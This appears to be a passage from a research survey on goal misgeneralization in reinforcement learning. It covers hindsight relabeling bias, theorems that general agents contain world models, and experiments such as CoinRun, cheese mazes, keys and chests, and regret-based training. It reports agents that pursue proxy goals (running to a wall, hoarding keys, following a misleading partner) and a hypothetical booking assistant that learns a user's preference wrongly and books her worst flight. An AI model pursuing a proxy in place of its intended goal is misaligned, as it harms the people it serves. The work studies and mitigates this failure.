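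In the chute example, the 100 original records can serve as the ones whose goal did not depend on the outcome, so α is 100/140. Each success then has weight 0.28 and each failure has weight 1.4. The 50 successes count as 14 and the 90 failures as 126, so the estimate is 14 in 140, or 10 percent.

Because f is initially unknown, USHER trains a second output of its network to predict it. The correction thus requires the learner to predict which goals its actions will lead to, which is close to what a world model does.

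The correction helped in tests with chance outcomes. A robot throwing a ball in uncertain wind succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent with ordinary relabeling. A simulated wheeled robot that sometimes found its shortcut blocked succeeded almost every time, compared with about half the time with ordinary relabeling. The difference was smaller on the physical robot, which succeeded 6 times in 10 with the correction and 4 times in 10 without it. USHER matched ordinary relabeling on deterministic robot-arm tasks, but it needed about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

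The guarantee is also weaker in practice. Schramm and colleagues limit the range of the weights to keep training stable, which can reintroduce some of the bias. Their proof also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The ball-throwing task violates this assumption slightly because the wind is fixed for a whole episode, and USHER underestimated its reward on that task.

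Unbiased methods are not always better. Blier and Ollivier designed a method that learns without relabeling and is unbiased even when outcomes depend on chance. But its updates vary more from sample to sample, and it failed to learn to push a cube with a robot arm, a task that ordinary relabeling can learn.

### A wrong goal or a wrong estimate?

The robot that jumps down the chute has the right goal but is wrong about how likely the chute is to work. If someone blocked the chute, it would take the six-step route, and if the chute worked every time, it would reach the goal. The mistake also occurs in the robot's training environment, without any distribution shift, so it is not goal misgeneralization.

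In the environments with the freezing action, the learner takes that action whatever goal it receives. An agent whose only goal was to be frozen would do the same, so an observer could easily confuse the two. One way to tell them apart is to correct the estimated odds and see whether the behavior changes. This is easier with a planner, because its estimate of the odds is in its world model, which one can correct without changing the goal, whereas a Q-value combines an outcome's worth and likelihood in a single number.

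Relabeling also involves a guess about goals. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, showed that it is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behavior what reward the agent was pursuing. For a recorded trajectory τ, they derive the best probability to assign to each possible task ψ:

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(R(τ, ψ) − log Z(ψ)).

Here p(ψ) is the prior probability of the task and R(τ, ψ) is the total reward the trajectory earns on it. The term Z(ψ) is larger for tasks on which high rewards are easy to get. If the reward is 0 for ending at the goal and minus infinity for ending anywhere else, the formula puts all the probability on the state where the trajectory ended, which is the simplest version of hindsight relabeling.

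The Z term matters when some tasks are easier than others. Suppose one trajectory earns 10 on task A and 0 on task B, and another earns 9 on A and 3 on B. Based on reward alone, both belong to A. If the tasks have equal prior probabilities and we estimate Z from these two trajectories, the first goes to A with probability 94 percent and the second to B with probability 78 percent. The second is more likely to go to B because it scores lower than the first on A but higher on B.

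This inference is wrong for the chute. When a robot lands in a room by luck, the inferred goal is that room, just as it would be if the robot had walked there on purpose. This mistake about the goal then leads to the mistaken estimate of the odds.

### When the map from states to goals is wrong

Relabeling can also teach a policy the wrong goal. In the cake example from classical planning, the delivery ends with the cake, the robot and the dog in the kitchen and the robot's hand free. If the map m returns the whole state, all four facts become the goal, and training treats a delivery that ends with the dog in the backyard as a failure. Regression avoids this mistake because it starts from the intended goal rather than from a final state, which does not show which of its facts mattered.

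Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, measured how much this mistake lowers success rates on simulated robot tasks. The official goal in one task was to put a cube in a certain place, but standard relabeling required the learner to reproduce an entire recorded state, including the gripper's position and the joints' speed. Across the object-handling tasks and five learning algorithms, the average success rate with standard relabeling was 24.5 percent. It rose to 55.0 percent when each training goal came with a list of the features that counted. A learner trained from the start on only the features relevant to the official task reached 60.6 percent. In simple mazes, where the state already matches what the goal specifies, all three methods scored about 47 percent.

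With standard relabeling, the learned estimate of distance to the goal stayed near its maximum even as the cube reached its target, because the rest of the state still did not match. This suggests that the learner, unlike the robot with the chute, had the wrong goal. This is not goal misgeneralization, however, because the training used the wrong test of success.

In other settings, no simple map exists. Matthews and colleagues point out that Hindsight Experience Replay assumes each state achieves exactly one goal. They adapted Craftax, a survival game, into a test with 512 goals. An agent can achieve several of these at once, such as having a stone pickaxe and standing beside a furnace. The game creates a new world for every episode, so the agent never sees the same observation twice, and it makes no sense to use a particular state as a goal.

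Their method of updating every goal from every transition needs no map, but it needs a way to check whether each goal has been met. It should also avoid the chute's bias, because each of the 100 jumps would count once for every goal. The robot's own goal would then get 10 successes and 90 failures.

Robots that follow instructions in ordinary language pose a further difficulty, because a recording of what a robot did does not include the instruction it satisfied. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model that handles images and text to infer the instruction from the robot's behavior. If that model often mistook "put the cup near the plate" for "put the cup on the plate", the policy could learn the wrong meaning for an instruction and then pursue the wrong goal.

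### What a policy must know to reach many goals

USHER learns to predict where actions lead because its correction needs those predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any policy that can reach a wide enough range of goals contains such predictions, however it was trained.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that stay the same over time. The agent must be able to reach any state from any other, and it must always see which state it is in. Its policy must be deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the policy's probability of success must be at least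 (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, with δ = 0 for an optimal policy.

In the proof, we recover the model by giving the policy choices and observing what it does. Suppose the robot can now climb back from wherever the chute drops it and jump again. We ask it to jump 100 times and give it two ways to succeed. It can step left first and then land at the target at most r times, or step right first and then land there more than r times. Its first step shows which option it chose.

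With a 10 percent chance per jump, the robot lands at the target 9 times or fewer with a probability of 0.45, and 10 times or fewer with a probability of 0.58. An optimal policy therefore steps right when r is 9 and left when r is 10. The policy switches at the median number of landings, and dividing that median by the number of jumps gives the chance of landing at the target, 0.1. We can repeat the procedure for every state, action and next state to reconstruct the rules of the environment without looking inside the policy.

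A policy that is less than optimal may choose the less likely option when the two are close, which blurs the point where it switches. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the recovered one, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.1 and an optimal policy, the error is at most about 0.04 at a depth of 101 and about 0.004 at a depth of 10,001. Even a policy that succeeds half as often as the best one must contain an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare transitions, where a small absolute error can be large relative to the probability. A policy could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still contain little information about rare events. This might matter if a distribution shift made those events common.

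An optimal policy for goals that must be achieved in a single step reveals almost nothing about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to rank the actions. If stepping right is more likely than stepping left to bring the robot to square 4, the optimal choice is right, whether that step works 60 percent of the time or 99 percent. Richens and colleagues proved that when a transition probability is estimated from such a policy, the best guaranteed bound on the error is 1, which rules nothing out because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

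They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, the trained agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. The result may hold more widely than the proof guarantees, though they tested only one small, artificial environment.

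Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that much simpler choices are enough. For the chute, we could offer the robot a choice between landing at the target on the next jump and missing it several times in a row. If the chance of landing is 10 percent, the probability of 21 misses in a row is 0.109, and the probability of 22 is 0.098. An optimal policy will therefore choose the misses when the number is 21 and the landing when it is 22. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the chance of landing is between 0.099 and 0.103.

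Cifuentes also extended the theorem to policies that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. At one half, a policy could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. A further extension covers agents that cannot fully observe their state, but it also shows that the test goals require little planning. The agent only has to identify the more likely option for its first choice. Because the goals have no deadline, it can then move at random and still do as well as possible. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if there were a penalty for taking longer.

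### How much of the contrast with planners remains

A policy that handles long sequences of subgoals contains the information needed to build a world model, so an agent may have such a model even if it does no explicit search. The model could be extracted and given to a planner to search forward or backward. This weakens the contrast between a policy that only reacts and a planner that uses a model of what its actions do.

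Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves the model exists but does not show that the agent uses it to plan. The policy could in principle be a huge table of responses, and an outsider could work out the model's probabilities from that table even if the agent never consulted them. The theorem also does not show whether an agent that does search internally starts from the goal or from the present.

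The theorem is also of limited help in finding out which goal an agent has learned. Its procedure works out the model from the policy and a known goal, but the goal is unknown when we suspect an agent of goal misgeneralization. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from the policy, but it needs a known model. If the corridor robot is commanded to go to its charger and competently enters the right-hand room instead, it fails the theorem's test of competence, so its choices need not reflect the true odds.

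Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes the policy is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, including its errors. If the robot with the chute chose among longer goals in line with its inflated estimate, the procedure would return about 36 percent. The true figure is 10 percent, so this would expose the error. We would still have to know which goal the robot was pursuing when it made each choice.

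The theorem does not cover policies trained toward a single objective. A robot that has only needed to go right can do so perfectly without any information about what would happen if it went left.

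## Experiments on policies trained toward one objective

A policy trained toward a single objective learns its goal only from reward, so it may learn a proxy that earns the same reward throughout training. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this experimentally in trained agents. They adapted games from Procgen, a suite that generates levels automatically so that agents have to learn general skills instead of memorizing a route. Their agents were neural networks that took only the screen image as input, did no explicit search and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

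### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

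An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had a small influence on its behavior. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

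Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more often when 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more variety helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the training coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level, and their agent then found coins anywhere, including in the first 80 percent, where it had never seen one during training. Training therefore doesn't have to cover every test situation to teach the right goal.

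*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes another remedy. Its agent, ACE, first trained on the usual levels, with the coin at the end, and then continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere and no information about reward. ACE learned to pursue the coin, but it needed experience of the second kind of level to do so.

Langosco and colleagues also investigated which wrong goal their agent had learned. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned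 to assign high value to being at the wall.

### Cheese, corners and colors

In the maze game, a mouse looks for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from one agent to the next. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. Small variations in every level therefore don't always work as well as they did in Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun.

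Features other than location can also mislead an agent. In a second version of the maze, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines, because "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" fit the training data equally well.

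*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) found a similar failure in a policy that is a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no tests. The tree solved a small grid in which the goal was always in the top right corner, but its tests showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. This suggests that the problem is not limited to neural networks. The result is weaker evidence of a wrong goal, though, because a policy trained on one fixed layout may have just memorized a route.

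### Means that become ends

In the keys and chests environment, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Langosco and colleagues' agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

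The agent needed keys to open chests, but it collected them as if they were valuable in themselves. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was an easier goal to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it got to open chests. Training also did little to discourage detours, because with a discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour lowered the value of the next chest by only about 5 percent.

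Shah and colleagues found a milder case in a grid with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it, and a shield destroys one monster. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. Language-model agents may also mistake a means for an end if a task has a long preparatory phase.

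In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the failure appeared in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it wasn't told, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. Shah and colleagues then gave it a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed this partner too, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

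The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the mistake, and it could still get around obstacles as well as before. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. Training had never rewarded the agent for following its partner, but did include a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. The agent's original developers suggested training with a wider range of partners.

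### Goals that outlast their training

Each of these experiments covers one or two possible proxies. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, instead measures an agent's preferences over many objects and relates them to its training history. Brown and Young used PPO to train agents in small random mazes, each with a goal object of a particular color and shape. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

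Brown and Young used three colors and four shapes in training, which gave 12 possible goals, and trained one agent on each. In a second stage, they trained copies of every agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which made 96 more agents and 108 in all. For the tests, they added another color and two more shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first.

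Training gave the agents no reason to rank these objects consistently, because each maze contained only one. To test whether they did so anyway, Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, and used the difference between two scores to predict how often an agent would choose one object over the other. They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Among held-out pairs that were not near-ties, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of cases on average. This average covers 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

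Shape usually influenced the choices more than color, but the outcome depended on which features competed. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had rewarded neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. It could already reach the new goal by looking for red, so it would have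 had little reason to learn the new shape.

In most of the test mazes, neither object was the training goal, so neither choice was wrong. The experiment therefore shows how goals generalize, but only some of its tests could reveal goal misgeneralization. Brown and Young trained each agent only once. They also used a single network design and training algorithm, so the preference for shape may be specific to that kind of network.

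### Predicting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young's model of this process, called latent policy gradients, replaces an agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten numbers, one for each color and shape. These numbers determine how much each feature is worth, and the value v of an object is the sum of the values of its color and shape. The model predicts that an agent alone with the object will reach it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). It simulates training by gradually changing the ten numbers to increase

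p + τh(p),

where h(p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and τ sets how much unpredictability the model allows. With no other object in the maze, v settles at 1/τ. Fitting the model to the agents gave τ = 0.698, so a fully trained goal has a value of about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81 percent chance of reaching it.

A simplified version shows how old goals persist. Suppose all values start at zero, the agent learns every feature equally fast, and learning about one feature never affects another. Each stage of training then adds (1.43 − v)/2 to the value of each of the goal's two features, where v is the goal's value before that stage.

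| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Red cross only | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 0.72 because it is red, so the second stage has only half as much value to add, and the cross shape ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Diamonds keep their value because the second stage never involves them. In this version, an agent just trained on red crosses would still choose a red diamond over a red cross about 59 percent of the time.

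The full model lets some features change faster than others, and lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. All the agents share its 57 adjustable settings. Using only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 percent of cases, excluding near-ties. This fell to 79.03 percent when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28 and 71.69 percent on the same two measures.

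These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the average prediction error hardly increased when they held out a quarter of the training histories. A model fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance. A version that ignored the order of the stages still scored 87.10 percent on the first measure, so order mattered less than the persistence of early goals might suggest.

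### When the revealing situations are rare

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average return over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way can learn a proxy goal if distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce true reward, are rare enough. The corridor robot's best possible return is 0.73. If the charger is on the left in 1 percent of training corridors, a robot that always goes right loses 0.73 in those and nothing in the others. Its average return is 0.0073 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best could easily produce this robot. In a building where every charger is on the left, its return would be zero.

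The theorem applies to any goals whose returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average return. If α is at most ε, at least one of those policies pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of deployment and pursuing the proxy can reduce the return by more than C in each, this policy loses more than βC on average. The theorem does not give the probability that training will find such a policy.

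Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to minimize the largest expected regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the levels:

minimize over policies π: max over level mixes Λ of G(π; Λ),

where G is the policy's expected regret. The adversary would give the robot that always goes right nothing but corridors with the charger on the left, for a regret of 0.73. A robot that finds the charger on either side has a regret of zero. They proved that any policy within ε of the minimum loses at most ε of true return on any mix of levels available to the adversary. This rules out every proxy that would cost more than ε, even if nobody has identified the proxy in advance.

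The guarantee requires that the adversary can create or find the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The simplest version also assumes that the policy can see the whole level. Maximizing the worst-case return instead would not work, because the adversary could choose a maze in which the cheese is unreachable. Every policy earns zero there, so improving in other mazes would not raise the worst-case return. The regret in such a maze is also zero, so choosing it would not help an adversary that maximizes regret.

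Researchers built three grid games: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. With ordinary training on a fixed mix, avoiding goal misgeneralization took about 10 percent distinguishing levels in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1 percent in the dish game. The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun therefore isn't enough in every game.

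Two regret-based methods increased the share of distinguishing levels as training went on. One stores levels with high regret and trains on them again, while the other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of them. In the corner game, both methods avoided goal misgeneralization when 1 percent of the levels in the training mix were distinguishing. When ACCEL could use the exact regret, it was robust in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing. When the mix had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

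Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return in each level, which is rarely known outside simple games. The practical version of ACCEL instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. In keys and chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. An agent that rarely opens many chests when chests are scarce has a low best score, so its estimated regret is small and the adversary skips the levels that would correct it.

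### Is acting forward to blame?

These policies all act forward from the present, but that alone cannot explain their failures. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 percent of the training levels and changed nothing else, the same kind of agent became much more likely to pursue it. The minimax-regret theorems also apply to any rule that assigns actions to situations, including a planner's, whether it searches forward or backward.

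Shah and colleagues give an example of an agent that explicitly maximizes a learned reward and still gets the goal wrong. A flight-booking assistant learns from two of Alice's past choices. Both times she took the only nonstop flight, which also left at night. She dislikes night flights and prefers cheap ones, but her choices are equally consistent with liking expensive night flights, as long as she strongly dislikes stops. The assistant happens to learn that she likes expensive night flights and later books the worst flight available. It compares every option before choosing, so the mistake comes from the ambiguous examples.

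Search could still affect which wrong goal an agent pursues. In CoinRun, the actor ran through the wall although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. A planner that used the critic's estimates to choose where to go would probably have stopped at the wall. Both agents would have ignored the coin, but they would have pursued different proxies despite learning from the same levels and rewards.

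Ambiguous training data are the best-supported cause of the failures, since adding levels that distinguished the intended goal from other goals reduced them in several games. The lack of a goal input plausibly contributed too, because an agent told to get the coin would have some information that reward alone did not provide. These experiments can't show how much the lack of a goal input matters, because they did not compare the policies with otherwise similar ones that received their goal as an input.

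These experiments also lack a group of planners trained on the same ambiguous levels with the same rewards. Isolating the effect of search direction would require half of those planners to search forward and half to search backward, using the same learned model of the game and the same learned test for success.

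## Experiments on agents that are given their goal

A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an input, but it still has to learn what that input means. If the corridor robot is given the command "go to the charger" in every episode and the charger is always on the right, it can learn to go right regardless of the command and still get perfect training scores.

Starace (2023), in *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, defines goal misgeneralization for agents of this kind. Suppose an agent has learned to pursue goal c₁ in training, and we command c₁ in a new setting. If M(c) measures how well the agent achieves goal c while under that command, the agent has misgeneralized when it capably pursues some other goal c₂ and

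M(c₂) > M(c₁).

To apply this test, an experimenter has to record which other goals the agent reaches. Most experiments on goal-conditioned policies record only success at the commanded goal, so a low score could reflect either goal misgeneralization or a capability failure.

A command can also be new in several ways. The goal itself may be new, as with an unfamiliar object on a familiar table. The goal may be farther away than any goal in training. The start and the goal may each be familiar even though no training trajectory contained both. Or the kind of goal may be familiar while the layout is new, as in a maze with its walls moved. Success in one of these cases doesn't imply success in the others.

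### A new object on a familiar table

In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to grasp whichever of five objects it was told to, and tested it on three new objects. They compared three kinds of goal input: a row of eight numbers with a 1 in the place assigned to the target and 0 elsewhere, a picture of the target, and a mask. The mask is an image that is black except for a white box over the target's current position in the arm's camera view.

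| Goal input | Success with training objects | Success with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Row of numbers | 13% | 20% |
| Picture | 62% | 28% |
| Mask | 89% | 90% |

The places reserved for the new objects never held a 1 during training, so those inputs had no learned meaning. But the arm rarely grasped even the familiar objects with this input, so its score shows little about generalization. The mask worked well because every target looks the same to the policy, a white box to move toward. All three versions used the same training algorithm, though learning rate and network size varied. The success rates come from each version's best training run.

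The mask leaves recognizing the target to whatever draws the box. For the results in the table, the simulator drew the box from the object's exact position. When an object detector drew it from a text description instead, success with new objects was 82 percent if the target was alone and 67 percent if two other objects were present. The detector sometimes marked the wrong object, and the arm then went toward it. An arm that grasps the wrong object for this reason has competently pursued the goal it received, so the fault is in the input. Wang and colleagues did not count wrong-object grasps separately, so the 28 percent for pictures could reflect clumsy grasps, wrong targets or both.

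### Distant goals and the waypoints on the way

Training on nearby goals is much easier than training on distant ones. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) asked when training on nearby goals is enough for a policy to reach distant ones. Let d(s, g) be the distance from state s to goal g, which in a simple case is the number of steps. A policy has horizon generalization if being optimal for every start s and goal g with d(s, g) less than some distance c makes it optimal for all starts and goals.

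They connect this to a property they call planning invariance. Suppose a planner proposes a waypoint w on the way from s to g. A policy π is invariant to that planner if

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w),

so it chooses the same action for the distant goal as for the waypoint. Such a policy gains nothing from having the planner break up the task. The planner in their proof picks the waypoint that minimizes d(s, w) + d(w, g). This sum treats the two ends of the route alike, so it makes no difference whether the planner looks for the waypoint from the start or from the goal.

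The distance has to be a quasimetric. It is zero from a state to itself and positive otherwise, and it obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), so a detour through w never shortens the trip. It can differ by direction, since a robot may drop down a chute in one step but need ten to climb back.

Squares 3, 4 and 5 of the corridor show how the proof works. Suppose training has taught the robot the best action whenever its goal is one step away, but has never included the trip from square 3 to square 5. Square 4 is on the way, because the one step from 3 to 4 and the one step from 4 to 5 add up to the full distance of 2. Planning invariance means the robot takes the same action when its goal is square 5 as when its goal is square 4, so it goes right. It is now on square 4 with its goal one step away, which training covered. The robot can therefore reach every goal two steps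 away. The full proof repeats this argument by induction, using waypoints two steps away to reach goals four steps away, then eight, and doubling the distance each time.

Without planning invariance, the argument fails at the first step, because a robot could be perfect at reaching adjacent squares and still go left whenever its goal is two squares to the right. Myers and colleagues proved that a policy can avoid this by always taking the action with the smallest quasimetric distance to the goal, because such a policy is invariant to the matching planner.

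The theorem also assumes that the policy succeeds at all nearby goals from every state. Without this assumption, a robot that always goes right would qualify. It ignores its commands, yet it is perfectly planning-invariant because it takes the same action for every goal and every waypoint. Myers and colleagues make the same point with a policy that acts at random. Planning invariance alone therefore doesn't protect against goal misgeneralization. The theorem excludes this robot only by assuming that the policy already obeys every short-range command. It also doesn't cover states where the policy fails at nearby goals, so it offers no guarantee in a new maze.

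### How much success survives each doubling

In practice, a policy succeeds less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of its success rate that remains after each doubling. If a policy always reaches nearby goals and η is 0.8, it reaches goals eight times as far away about 51 percent of the time (0.8³, for three doublings). If η is 0.5, it reaches them 12.5 percent of the time.

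They also define a policy's reach, which adds up its success rate over all distances, in units of the distance it handles perfectly. In the worst case this is

1 + η / (1 − 2η) for η below ½,

and it is infinite for η of ½ or more. An η of 0.1 gives a reach of 1.125, hardly better than no generalization, and an η of 0.4 gives a reach of 3. An infinite reach is less impressive than it sounds, because the success rate can still fall toward zero as goals get farther away. It only has to fall slowly enough for the sum to keep growing.

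Myers and colleagues first tested the theory on a small navigation task, using only short trajectories for training. One policy used measured travel times between pairs of states, and a second used the same times corrected to obey the triangle inequality. The second policy generalized almost perfectly to distant goals, and adding a planner did not improve it.

The next experiments used neural networks instead of the table of travel times. CMD-1, whose network has the triangle inequality built in, had an η of about 0.8. Networks that used the straight-line distance between learned representations of the state and the goal had an η of about 0.5. Apart from the random policy, the methods that needed a planner least tended to generalize best.

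This experiment compared directions in training, not in search. Three of the networks with straight-line distances learned different predictions: one predicted the goal from the current state and action, one did the reverse, and one did both. All three had an η of about 0.5. CMD-1 also learned to predict backward from the goal, so its advantage over the backward network with straight-line distances must come from something else, most likely the form of the distance. Myers and colleagues report that the choice of prediction can make some difference, but this experiment gives no sign that learning backward from the goal is a large advantage in itself.

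In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals at most 10 meters away. Some methods then reached goals farther away, but none generalized perfectly. Methods with a quasimetric network also had a higher η in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid. All these results measure success at the commanded goal. If a robot fails to reach a goal 50 meters away, η is the same whether it fell over or walked to a nearer place it knew from training.

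### Goals that no single trajectory reached

Suppose the training data for the corridor contain two kinds of trip, from square 1 to square 3 and from square 3 to square 5. Together they cover the route from square 1 to square 5, but no single trip does. Combining parts of different trajectories is called stitching.

A policy that learns by copying recorded actions can fail here even with hindsight relabeling, because relabeling takes its goals from later in the same trajectory. From square 1, those goals are only squares 2 and 3. The training data includes square 1 as a start and square 5 as a goal, but never together, so the policy's response to that pair depends on how its network extrapolates. Q-learning can learn to get from square 1 to square 5, because its estimates at square 3 draw on both kinds of trip and its updates pass those estimates back to square 1.

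Ghugare and colleagues identified this weakness of supervised learning in 2024. They attribute it to the data coming from several policies, an explanation that *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) builds on. Relabeling draws each goal from the states that one of those policies went on to reach, while the test draws goals from the states that could be reached by following one policy for a while and then another. The two sets of goals differ whenever separate policies covered separate parts of a route.

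Lawson and colleagues' remedy, TD-Aug, supplies the missing goals during training. It learns a model of the states that an agent might be in at a random time in the future after taking action a in state s. If M is this distribution and P the distribution of the next state, then

M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ E[M(· | s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The model's prediction for one state therefore uses its own prediction for the next. At square 3, it has learned from the trips to square 5, so at square 1 it can generate square 5 as a possible future. Training then attaches this imagined goal to the recorded step right from square 1. When the policy later acts, it does no search and no longer needs the model.

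The method was tested in mazes. Each training trip covered at most four cells, but the tests included trips across the whole maze. In one maze, holes sent the agent to a random place.

| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze | Maze with random jumps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, with ordinary relabeling | 55% | 26% | 0% | 44% | 31% |
| With imagined goals, no stitching | 70% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 37% |
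| With goals from step-by-step rollouts | 94% | 51% | 0% | 40% | 46% |
| TD-Aug | 99% | 97% | 54% | 66% | 79% |
| GCIQL | 74% | 40% | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| QRL | 88% | 89% | 54% | 2% | 58% |

The first four rows use the same kind of copying policy, trained for a million steps, and differ in the goals attached to the recorded actions. In the versions with imagined goals, half of all the goals were imagined. The version without stitching learned only from what happened later in each trajectory and hardly improved on ordinary relabeling, so extra synthetic goals are not enough. The comparison is slightly uneven because TD-Aug's model had a horizon of about 500 steps and the model without stitching had one of about 100. Lawson and colleagues chose the shorter horizon because that model did worse with a longer one.

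GCIQL is a goal-conditioned relative of Q-learning, and QRL learns a quasimetric. Because the algorithms differ, their rows don't isolate the effect of the training goals. QRL scored 54 percent in the giant maze, where GCIQL scored zero. This fits Myers and colleagues' argument that the triangle inequality helps with distant goals. QRL scored 2 percent in the maze with random jumps, which suggests that this advantage can disappear when outcomes depend on chance.

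The gains were less clear when a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate from images. TD-Aug raised the average score from 29 to 56 percent, but a copying policy with a more standard way of processing images scored 45 percent without TD-Aug. Another algorithm, HIQL, scored 69 percent. In tests with blocks and buttons, copying succeeded 44 percent of the time after training on long, varied recordings. After training on recordings that each contained a single action, such as placing one block, it succeeded 13 percent of the time on the same tasks. TD-Aug raised this to 52 percent.

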